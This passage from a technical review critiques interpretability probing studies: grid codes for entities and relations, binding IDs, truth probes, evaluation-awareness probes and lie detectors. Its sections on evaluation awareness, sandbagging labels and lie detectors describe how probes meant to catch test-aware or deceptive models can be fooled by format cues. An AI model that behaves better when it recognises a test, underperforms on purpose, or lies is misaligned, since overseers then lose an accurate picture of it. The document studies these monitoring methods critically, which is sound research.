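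Shuffling tests the layout explanation. The layout probe still predicts the relation index correctly for the first entity, but for the other two, place within the sentence is unrelated to the relation. The average squared error is then (0 + 2.5 + 2.5)/3 = 1.67, compared with a variance of 1.25, so the R² for the relation index is −0.33. Even if the probe predicted the entity index perfectly, its average R² over the two indices would be 0.33, far below 0.8, so the projection must be using something other than place within the sentence.

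A third set of texts delays the return to an entity. One says where a window, a glass and a keyboard were made before giving the remaining facts about the window. Dai and colleagues tried delays of one, two and three attributes. Scores were again high, and projections transferred between the versions with little loss. This is their best evidence for the entity index. The previous section's formula for predicting the entity from place in the text, 0.545 + 0.224p, would have an R² of 0.22 for delays of one and three attributes, and 0.00 for a delay of two. To score well, a projection has to give the window in the fourth fact the same entity index as the window in the first.

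None of these changes affects the wording. A birthplace has r = 1 in the original, shuffled and deleted city texts, so the verb remains a cue to the relation index. But another of the study's tests suggests that the projection captures meaning. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which a person's first two relations had similar meanings, as did the last two. In other texts, only the first three or only the last three were similar. Similar relations gave similar projected activations, and this pattern was less clear with a random projection.

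They rightly present this as evidence that the subspace is more than positional. The similar relations were always neighbours in the text, but the boundary between the groups moved from one design to another, and the similarities moved with it. However, the finding also weakens the claim that the subspace encodes an abstract index. If the projection captures what a relation means, and each meaning has a fixed index, then the projection can score well from meaning alone.

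### The thirteen patterns and their exception

The broadest check uses 13 discourse patterns with 1,000 stories each, in the city and country domains, and R² was around 0.95 for every pattern. Patterns 1 and 5 are the four-fact and six-fact texts from the previous section. Patterns 11 and 12 are identical as printed, so at most twelve patterns are distinct. Pattern 10 has ten facts in the list of patterns but nine in the sample story.

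Dai and colleagues take the stable score as evidence against an artifact of repetition, but they fitted a separate regression to each pattern. Within a pattern, each place in the text belongs to the same cell in nearly every story. In pattern 5, the layout predicts the relation index with an R² of 0.94 and the entity index perfectly. The average of the two scores is 0.97, above the reported 0.95. In pattern 4, where each person shares one relation with the next, a single count of attributes predicts the two indices with R² of 0.91 and 0.94. This may be why the study found that one direction was enough for patterns 1 to 4.

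Training on one pattern and testing on another is a stricter check. A layout probe fitted to pattern 5 and tested on pattern 8, which has eight facts, would predict the relation index with an R² of only 0.39. Even if it predicted the entity index perfectly, its average R² across the two indices would be 0.69. Dai and colleagues show their scores as heatmaps and describe the transfer as good. Layout alone cannot explain scores well above 0.69, though the wording is again the same in every pattern.

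Patterns 1 to 3, which have only four facts, are the exception. Projections transferred poorly between them and the dense patterns in both directions. The paper attributes this to the redundancy of the entity index in patterns 1 to 3, and adds that a projection from a dense pattern works well on them if it has to predict only the relation index.

A rival explanation is that a projection fitted to four-fact texts may contain either an entity code or a relation code. This accounts well for the failures to transfer from sparse patterns to dense ones. The formula 0.5 + 0.7r, which predicts the entity index well in pattern 1, has an R² of −0.79 in pattern 13, where each person has three relations. Dai and colleagues also attribute these failures to the limited structure of the simple patterns, so the two explanations largely agree on this direction of transfer.

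Transfer from dense to sparse is harder for their account to explain. Redundant labels can prevent a regression from learning two separate codes, but they don't prevent a working projection from decoding both. If one direction tracks the entity index in pattern 13, it should also track it in pattern 1, where Lee is still the first person and Rick the second.

To omit the entity index only when it isn't needed, the model would have to change its code before there was any evidence that the text was sparse. When it reaches Rick's city, it has processed only two facts, and these don't show whether a relation will recur later in the text.

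A dependence on place fits this failure better. Fitting the entity index to a fact's place p in pattern 13 gives the formula 0.5 + 0.3p. In pattern 1, the third person's facts are in places 3 and 4 instead of 7 to 9, and the formula's R² is −0.85. The relation index would still transfer because the wording hasn't changed. The study found this same combination of failure on the entity index and success on the relation index. The entity direction seems to depend partly on how many facts the text contains, though the results with delayed mentions show that place can't be the whole explanation.

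### Transfer to other domains

Changing the domain removes the wording cue but keeps the layout, since "manufactured in" has little in common with "was born in". When Dai and colleagues applied a projection from one domain directly to another, R² was typically between 0.45 and 0.8, which they call moderate. They concluded that a single projection for all domains was unlikely.

The scores improved when they added a translation vector to each activation before applying the projection. For a move from domain 2 to domain 1, the vector is the difference between the average activations for the same cell:

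Δ(e,r) = mean h₁(e,r) − mean h₂(e,r)

Each cell has its own vector, so to translate an activation, the researcher has to know its entity and relation indices, which the projection is supposed to predict. Adding Δ(e,r) moves each cell's domain 2 average exactly to its domain 1 average, whatever the activations in domain 2 contain.

Suppose the country activations carry no relation information, so the city projection predicts 2.5 for all of them. The vectors for the four relations then change the prediction by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4. This perfect score comes entirely from the labels.

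Dai and colleagues considered whether the vectors contain index information and found the idea only partly supported. In some cases, such as moving from objects to cities, the projection did worse on the vector alone than on the untranslated activations. But this is what we should expect if the vector supplies the missing part of the label. With W for the projection, and leaving out constants,

W·Δ(e,r) = (e,r) − W·mean h₂(e,r)

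The vector contains little information about the label and adds little to the prediction when the untranslated activations already predict the label well, but it contains most of the information when they predict it badly.

The other comparisons don't remove the problem. Random vectors and vectors with a random direction or length did worse, but they would also do worse if the labels were responsible. A single matrix fitted to map one domain's activations onto the other's also did worse. This method was fairer because it needs no labels at test time.

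The paper's explanation also implies a better test. The proposal is that an activation is the sum of an index feature and a domain feature, and that translation corrects the domain feature. If so, one vector for each pair of domains would be enough, and the cell would not need to be known. Without such a test, the evidence for transfer is the range of 0.45 to 0.8 obtained before translation.

| Test | Reported R² | Does place in the text predict the entity? | Does place in the sentence predict the relation? | Does wording predict the relation? |
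|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted attributes | about 0.8 | mostly | mostly | yes |
| Shuffled attributes | about 0.8 | yes | no | yes |
| Delayed mentions | high | weakly | partly | yes |
| Another pattern | good, except patterns 1–3 | partly | partly | yes |
| Another domain, no translation | 0.45 to 0.8 | yes | yes | no |

Shuffling removes the cue from position in the sentence but keeps the wording, while a new domain changes the wording but keeps the position. No test removes both cues, so the projection could use some of each. Suppose it recovers the entity index perfectly and predicts the relation index by averaging two estimates, one from position and one from wording. On shuffled texts, its R² would be 0.67 for the relation index and 0.83 on average across the two indices. In a new domain, if the wording estimate stays at its mean of 2.5, these figures would be 0.75 and 0.88. Both averages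 exceed the reported scores, so the two cues together are enough to explain those scores without an abstract relation index.

### Middle layers and order of mention

Dai and colleagues connect the peak near layer 15 with the hypothesis that middle layers build up features of the text. The peak could also fit a position code, because the layers of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models have to construct any position code that a probe can read. Both families use rotary position embedding, as do the models that *Where Position Matters* (2026) examined. *RoSA* (2025) explains that this method rotates vectors inside each attention head, so it adds nothing to the input activation. The same peak would be reasonable evidence against a position code in older models, which add a position vector to each token at the input and so make position available from the start.

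Token position could also explain a decline in later layers. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations at each token position over thousands of texts. The averages formed a smooth, low-dimensional curve in most layers of several models, including Llama 2, but the curve could collapse in the last few layers.

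*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the order of facts. Zhou recorded activations at the last token of a question such as "What does Bob eat?" and compared questions about different facts. In early layers, the activation depended on the person named. Later, it depended more on the order in which the text had stated the relevant fact. This effect peaked at block 18 in Qwen2.5 7B and block 9 in Llama 3.1 8B, after which the content of the answer mattered more. An order code can therefore rise and fall across layers as the grid does, so the middle-layer peak doesn't help us choose between them.

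Zhou also tested whether order of mention explains the results better than a grid. The texts gave two facts about each of two people: Alice eats the apple and carries the pear, and Bob eats the plum and carries the peach. The average change in activation from a question about Alice to the same question about Bob gives a vector that can switch the model's answer in new texts. Zhou then rearranged the facts in two ways and compared the vector for the original pair of questions with one chosen by the facts' new positions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the original vector produced the intended answer in 9.0% of cases, and the vector chosen by position did so in 69.7%.

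If the grid numbered entities by first appearance, Alice would still be entity 1 in one of the two rearrangements, so the original vector should have worked in up to half the cases. The results were less pronounced in the other two models, at 17.6% against 40.8% in Gemma 3 4B and 6.2% against 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B.

A grid also implies that the change for a new person and the change for a new relation add up to the change for both. In Qwen, a joint vector, measured for both changes together, selected the intended answer in 68.5% of cases, compared with 43.8% for the sum of the two separate vectors. The part of the joint vector that the sum missed was about half as long as the joint vector.

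These results concern the end of the question, while the grid's main evidence comes from the attributes, and a model could use different codes in the two places. An additive code is possible. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer model, trained on a synthetic retrieval task, that writes an address for each fact. A sum of an entity part and a relation part explained 99.8% of the variance in these addresses. A claim about a grid needs this kind of direct measurement, which a plot of fitted projections doesn't provide.

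### Interventions along the grid

Interventions provide separate evidence, because they test whether the model uses the directions the regression found. Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to", where Sean lives in Perm. A direct question would have let the model find the answer by matching words in the text.

The researchers first moved an attribute's activation to each of 10,000 points on the plane of the top two directions and recorded its logit, the raw score that the model gives to that word as an answer. The plane divided into regions, and each attribute's logit was highest in the region for its own pair of indices and fell gradually with distance. Some regions were missing in some domains, which they attribute to sparse sampling, the choice of settings and the limits of two dimensions. A code for order of mention could produce a similar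 map, because in texts with a fixed layout each region also corresponds to one position in the text.

The next test changed activations by increasing amounts along either the grid directions or random ones. Accuracy fell sharply for the grid directions and barely changed for the random ones, so the model depends on something in the grid subspace. But the control is weak, because a random subspace of a few dimensions out of 4,096 contains almost none of what the model uses. A better control would make changes of the same size along directions fitted to predict position in the text.

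The steering tests are the most informative. In one example, a table was manufactured in Australia, and a brush was crafted in China and designed in France. Given the pair "table" and "Australia", the model should answer "China" for the brush. Shifting the activation at "Australia" from relation 1 to relation 2 changes the answer to "France". Across all five domains and both models, such shifts lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer expected after the shift. Shifting the entity index at the name in the question had the corresponding effect, as did steering at the question's last token.

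The same pattern appeared in shuffled texts, which is evidence against the idea that the shift changes position within the sentence. The text about the brush mentions France before China, so a shift from the first position to the second would have favoured China. Instead, the model moved to the other relation. The shift might have changed an order number, or it might have changed the meaning from "manufactured in" to "designed in". Either change would lead to "France".

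The steering results are also changes in logits, which don't show how often the model's answer changed. The authors chose the strength of each shift by searching over values from 0.4 to 1.6, so the effect sizes partly depend on that choice.

Finally, they looked for the attention heads involved, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. By replacing one head's output at a time, they identified a small group, mostly in the middle layers. Disabling the highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling random ones. These results help locate the retrieval process but don't show what information the heads read.

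### Separate texts and real documents

Two tests clearly separate training data from test data. In one, which used the model Tulu 2 13B, a projection fitted with different names and nouns was used to match a gender to an occupation in 400 short texts. It was right 95% of the time when the match followed a stereotype and 94% when it went against one. Asking the model directly gave about 56% in the second case. The projection therefore wasn't relying on stereotypes, but in the printed example the genders come in the same order as the occupations. If the other texts share this layout, order alone would be enough to match them.

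The other test used Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations. Dai and colleagues numbered the relations in the order the dataset lists them, fitted a projection on the training documents and tested it on others. R² was higher for the 50 test documents most similar to the training set than for the middle 50 or the 50 least similar. They conclude that the grid can be recovered in real text when the context is familiar.

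But familiar documents also share conventions. The paper's example is a short biography that gives a politician's birth year, nationality, party and office, numbered 1 to 4. In a collection of many such biographies, a probe could predict the relation index from the kind of attribute, because a year tends to come first and an office last. The dependence on similarity is at least as consistent with this explanation as with a general grid.

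The authors acknowledge that their main texts are synthetic and may miss much of the variety of natural writing. They did not study how the model builds the subspace, or what happens when an entity in one sentence becomes an attribute in another. They also write that models may rely on "surface-level cues or statistical regularities", and that they did not measure how these interact with the grid.

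### What the case establishes

In stories of this kind, both models' activations at an attribute contain linearly readable information about whose attribute it is and which relation it belongs to. The projections still work when mentions are delayed, so position in the text can't explain all of the entity information. Nor can position in the sentence explain all of the relation information, since the projections also work on shuffled texts. The models also use these directions when they answer, which makes the finding much stronger than a good regression score alone would.

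It is unclear whether the relation coordinate encodes the relation's order number, as the grid requires, or its meaning. Shuffled stories that also vary which relation comes first would help distinguish the two. If the coordinate encodes order, a birthplace would have r = 1 in some stories and r = 4 in others, and a projection tested on new stories would have to follow that change. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports a usable code for entities and relations but does not prove that the grid is independent of the template.

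## When the probe reads format or wording

One program generated all the texts in the grid study, so their cues lay in the order and choice of facts. Many other probing studies take each class of prompts from a different source, such as test questions from benchmarks and ordinary requests from chat logs. The classes then differ in layout and phrasing as well as in the property of interest, and a probe can use any of these differences.

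### Tests and ordinary requests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave better in them than elsewhere. Several research groups have trained linear probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts usually look like benchmark items, with a formal question and lettered options, while ordinary prompts are free-form messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two differences by crossing context with format, which gives four sets of prompts:

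- benchmark tests, from three collections of knowledge, science and arithmetic questions (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K)
- conversational tests, which are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue
- ordinary requests, which are users' first messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations
- rewritten requests, which are ShareGPT messages that the model DeepSeek-V3 turned into multiple-choice questions or word problems

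The median benchmark item was 248 characters long and the median ShareGPT message only 113, so a probe could have distinguished them by length. To prevent this, Devbunova sorted the benchmark items into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per set.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token, trained only on benchmark tests and ordinary requests. A second probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

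| Training data | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Ordinary requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels follow format in every column. Rewriting the requests in the benchmark layout kept their subjects but raised the share labelled "evaluation" from 0% to 94.5%. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the requests in a formal, academic tone without that layout, and the probe labelled almost none of those "evaluation", so the use of a model for the rewriting doesn't explain the rise. The pattern was the same at all five layers that Devbunova reports in full, from 8 to 31.

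Some of the first multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included an answer, which made the effect look smaller than it was. The probe labelled only 55% to 70% of that batch "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe gave that label to 94% to 95%.

### Testing the repair

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four sets "successfully learns the underlying concept", but it may have learned to detect the source of the prompts instead. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, either directly or after rewriting, and no evaluation prompt does. The test prompts were a held-out 20% of the same four sets, so a probe that detected the source would score just as well.

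The conversational tests make this explanation hard to dismiss. A full MuTual item asks for the best reply to a dialogue, but Devbunova kept only the first line and describes the result as an approximation. Nothing in a single line of dialogue makes it a test, so the standard probe's 0% may be the right answer, and the second probe's 100% probably reflects something about how MuTual lines are written. The rewritten requests raise the opposite doubt, since most readers would take a question with four lettered options for a test, no matter who first asked it. In both cases the label records where a prompt came from, which the model can detect only through the text.

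Prompt length also becomes a cue again, because Devbunova matched it only between the benchmark tests and the ordinary requests. The MuTual lines are shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer, so a short prompt in the combined training data is more likely to be an "evaluation" prompt.

The repaired probe might also succeed just because the four sources differ in style. Four groups can form two pairs in three ways: by context, by format, or diagonally, with benchmark tests and ordinary requests on one side and the other two sets on the other. If the four average activations don't lie in a single plane, they form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any two of its corners from the other two. The averages of four sources with different styles will almost certainly form a tetrahedron in 4,096 dimensions. If each group is compact enough, a linear probe will then succeed at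 all three groupings, including the diagonal one, which corresponds to no concept. Training a probe on the diagonal grouping would be an easy control. If that probe also scored near 99%, the repaired probe's success would show only that the four sources are distinguishable.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". We would expect this result if the probes detect resemblance to ShareGPT, because these test prompts read like user requests. The evidence is weak, though, because the model itself may not recognise the prompts as tests.

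Testing the repaired probe on new sources, without retraining it, would help to settle the question. The test could use requests from another chat collection, such as WildChat, and benchmark questions rephrased as casual messages. If the probe responds to context, it should label the first group "deployment" and the second "evaluation". A probe that only distinguishes the original sources would not be expected to label both correctly.

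A different design takes both classes from the same source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task twice, once as a user's request for help and once with wording that indicates a test, such as a reference to a benchmark. The two prompts match in style, length and topic, so the probe can't use their source to tell the classes apart. They still differ in framing, and the probe might learn to detect only words such as "benchmark". The direction it finds may also depend on the particular framings chosen.

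### When source and label are identical

In the evaluation-awareness study, source and label could in principle vary independently. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case in which they can't. Researchers who compare types of reasoning often take deductive problems from one benchmark, inductive problems from a second and abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation, from a third. With 250 problems of each type, a linear probe on Qwen3 14B identified the type with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels are the same.

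Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained all of the original separation.

This conclusion doesn't follow. A regression on source predicts the average activation for each benchmark, and subtracting it gives all three groups the same average. Even if the model really did have three reasoning modes, each with its own direction, the subtraction would remove those directions too, because each mode occurs in only one benchmark. Accuracy would still fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal and suggest subtracting only option count and length, which would be a fairer test.

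They also tried to classify the problems from option count alone and report 33.3% accuracy. But two of the benchmarks have four options and the third has two, so a classifier using option count can identify the third and guess between the other two, for an accuracy of 67%. The check was probably faulty. Their comparison of the two four-option benchmarks is more useful. The probe separated them almost perfectly, so it had cues other than option count.

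Wording can cause probe errors even when layout doesn't. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes had clearly outperformed a classifier given only the prompts' words, but much of that advantage disappeared on the independent set.

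### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes have the longest record of such failures. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe for LLaMA 30B and trained it on plain true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probe's accuracy on scientific facts, a topic absent from its training data, was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but it fell to 37% to 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

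A probe unaffected by "not" would misclassify a negated statement whenever it classified the plain one correctly, so 82% accuracy on plain statements would become 18% on negated ones. The observed scores lie about two-thirds of the way from 82% to 18%. The probe seems to have relied mainly on something that "not" leaves unchanged, such as how strongly the words go together. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the plain versions of the scientific facts. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

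Another early approach trained probes without truth labels. Contrast-consistent search takes two copies of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. It minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that both terms can be zero for many features besides truth. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the question, coded as 1 or 0. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, so the formula does not favor truth over h.

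Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They asked for the sentiment of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Principal component analysis, a clustering method and many runs of contrast-consistent search detected the added word instead.

The added words were not correlated with sentiment, so they were not a template confound as defined earlier. A supervised probe is unlikely to use a cue that doesn't predict its labels, but a method without labels can pick up a strong cue even when it is unrelated to sentiment.

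In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They note that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the final word of the prompt. They also found that an instruction to interpret questions literally raised the probes' accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions, although the questions and answers stayed the same.

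### Do truth directions transfer?

Later results are more favourable to truth probes, though they depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated new plain statements almost perfectly but ranked negated ones backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both.

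Poulis and colleagues also divided the variation related to truth into a part that reverses when a statement contains "not" and a part that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing part accounted for about 38% and the stable part for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the stable part dominated in the middle layers. This suggests that early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, which is what a probe there reads, and that later layers combine this with the negation.

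However, this can't fully explain the failure in 2023, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer network. Their model was also older, and their probe was non-linear, so it could have found a more complicated pattern in the training statements.

The prompt template changed the direction as well. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction was almost orthogonal to the one found without the question, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers. But directions found with differently worded questions were closely aligned. The change therefore seems to depend more on whether the prompt asks for a judgement than on its exact wording. If so, the model processes a statement differently when asked to judge it, and a researcher who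 used only bare statements would miss this.

Probes can also transfer poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on five cities scored 0.82. Transfer between simple and multi-step arithmetic was also poor. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that format had a similar effect. Probes trained on single statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie, but less well to other formats, including ones where the lie came earlier.

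The evidence so far supports the existence of a direction that, at suitable layers, tracks the truth of simple facts across topics and negation, but not of a single truth direction that works for every task and format.

### Lies, instructions and the system prompt

Lie detectors face a further problem because researchers usually obtain lies by asking the model for them. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The true answers came from a model told to be a helpful assistant, and the false ones from a model told to be something else, such as a conspiracy theorist. These instructions were in the system prompt, the text placed before the conversation, so the system prompt alone was enough to predict whether an answer was labeled true or false.

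To remove that cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt, such as the conspiracy theorist's. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that reads activations after the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of another probe, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438, while those of two other probes hardly changed.

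A probe that read only the system prompt would have fallen to 0.5, because the prompt no longer differed between true and false answers. Scores below 0.5 require a cue that now favors false answers. Under a conspiracy-theorist prompt, the true answer is out of character, so it is less likely and contrary to the instruction. A probe that scores likely or obedient answers as honest will score the false answer higher.

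A direct test of obedience used questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer to be in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception gave completely reversed rankings on another test.

They then trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with shared persona prompts and 1.000 on each of the three tests for specific cues. The persona score is more informative than the perfect scores, which are unsurprising because the new training data broke the same links between truth and other properties that two of the tests were designed to break. But on Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 with shared persona prompts, so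 at least one important cue remains unknown.

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues through the labels themselves. Let c be +1 if a model's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. They added the word "True" (t = +1) or "False" (t = −1) after each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was right:

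z = c·t

All four combinations were equally common, so neither the answer nor the added word alone could predict z. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that features of the answer, such as its length, can no longer serve as shortcuts.

But answer length and the added word can still predict z together. Let a be +1 for a short answer and −1 for a long one, and suppose that a equals c in 70% of cases. Then a·t equals z in the same 70%, so a probe that multiplies length by the added word can predict z with 70% accuracy. A linear probe can't compute this product itself, but the paper's main probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, can.

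That probe, trained on one set of trivia questions, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. It beat probes trained with ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of six comparisons, but those probes also used a different token, which may account for some of the gap. The linear method that did best on the original trivia questions scored 0.56 to 0.70 on the two new datasets. Its scores are mostly lower, but they are better evidence that something about correctness transfers, because the design does restrict what a linear probe can use.

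### Which tokens the probe reads

The effect of format can also depend on how researchers combine the activations from a response. Some average over every token, and others over only the last few. In a 100-token response, the last four tokens contribute 4% of the full average, so the two methods emphasise very different parts of the text.

A small experiment posted online in September 2026 illustrates this. The experimenter trained deception probes on 287 role-playing responses in free dialogue and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses labelled for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The experimenter then replaced each test response with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC changed as follows.

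| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit therefore seemed to help or harm the probe, depending on which tokens went into the average. The two changes differed by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448.

This evidence comes from one small model, and the fixed sentence barely affected the whole-response score in an earlier test with Gemma 2 9B. The replacement also changed more than format, because it deleted the reasoning that the deception labels were based on. In addition, a question's source dataset predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may have relied on the source. The result is a good reason to report which tokens a study averages, but it doesn't show which method detects deception better.

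### When the model relies on the format too

Models may learn to rely on layout and phrasing, because these go together with subject and purpose in the training text. A probe that reads such cues therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake, though this report has treated it as one so far.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) produced this reliance deliberately. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, had its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech). The models completed 92% to 94% of facts correctly in the pattern used for training, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact.

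Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the original pattern left accuracy at 90% to 93%, even though the sentences no longer had the right meaning. Filling the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%. The pattern was therefore not enough by itself, but changing it lowered accuracy far more than reversing the meaning did.

Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. With synonyms in the prompt, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying sentiment was 0.69 for familiar templates and 0.36 for others. They call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o's training included those templates. The method also creates some of the drop, since it counts a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Any model sensitive to wording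 would tend to do better on those templates. The experiment with OLMo 2 doesn't have this problem.

In the specially trained models, a probe for the type of fact might well read the sentence pattern. Because the pattern also affects the model's answers, the probe would have detected something real about the model, even though the researcher would call it a confound.

The same may be true of evaluation awareness. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned task format or artificial-looking details. In models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and most of the rest referred to known benchmarks or the purpose of the prompt.

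Stated reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary wrote the prompts for this test to contain format cues and artificial details, which probably makes the models look more dependent on such cues than they would be on other prompts.

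Devbunova's 94.5% is an error rate only if the rewritten requests count as ordinary use, and given these findings, Llama 3.1 8B may not treat them that way. Asking the model to classify all four sets would help. If it also classifies the rewritten requests as tests, the standard probe matches the model and differs only from the researcher's labels. If it classifies them as ordinary requests, the probe has picked up a representation of format that doesn't determine the model's classification.

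Whether decoded structure belongs to the model or the dataset may differ between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), even the mildest rewording of test prompts made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate at telling tests from deployment, and made some others more accurate. Probes in the same study separated test prompts from deployment prompts well even when the models' own answers were close to chance.

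## Structure that a design conceals

The confounds discussed so far can make a model appear to represent more than it does, but a dataset can also make it appear to represent less. If a text is so short that several mechanisms would give the same answer, researchers can't tell them apart experimentally and may conclude that the model has only the mechanism they were looking for. If the texts vary a great deal, a probe may fail to decode information that the activations contain.

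### Binding in texts with two or three entities

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Bangkok" when asked about Bob, a model has to keep track of which country belongs to which person. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do it with abstract labels, or binding IDs:

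1. The model gives each entity-attribute pair a label k, which doesn't depend on the particular name or country.
2. At the entity's token, it adds a vector for that label to the activation.
3. At the attribute's token, it adds a matching vector.
4. When asked about Bob, it looks for the attribute whose label matches Bob's.

The activations are then sums:

entity: f(e) + b(k)  
attribute: f′(a) + b′(k)

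To test this in LLaMA 30B, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the vectors for the two labels by averaging over 500 texts. They added the difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. Swapping the labels on both the people and the countries restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, as the theory predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

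The vectors also worked across tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between labels with differences measured on other kinds of text. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own vectors, 80% with vectors from texts about favourite foods, 71% with those from texts about coloured shapes, and 47% with those from short biographies. With random vectors or none, it was about 30%, close to the 33% expected by chance. A code that depended on the words "lives in" would not have transferred to coloured shapes.

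But all of these templates pair the first entity with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on. This is true even of the template whose vectors gave 87%, which names all the people before all the countries. The label k therefore always matches the order of mention, so a vector that encoded only "mentioned second" would have transferred just as well as one that encoded an abstract label.

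Feng and Steinhardt did test position by changing the two people's apparent positions until they had traded places, and the answers barely changed. But they did this after the model had computed the activations. If the model had already stored "second" in Bob's activation, it would have moved with him.

### A code for order

The 2024 study by Dai and colleagues found a direction for order of mention and provides evidence that the label is an order number. With seven objects in seven boxes, moving the first box's activation one step along the direction made the model name the second object, moving it two steps made the model name the third, and so on, with an occasional repeat or skip.

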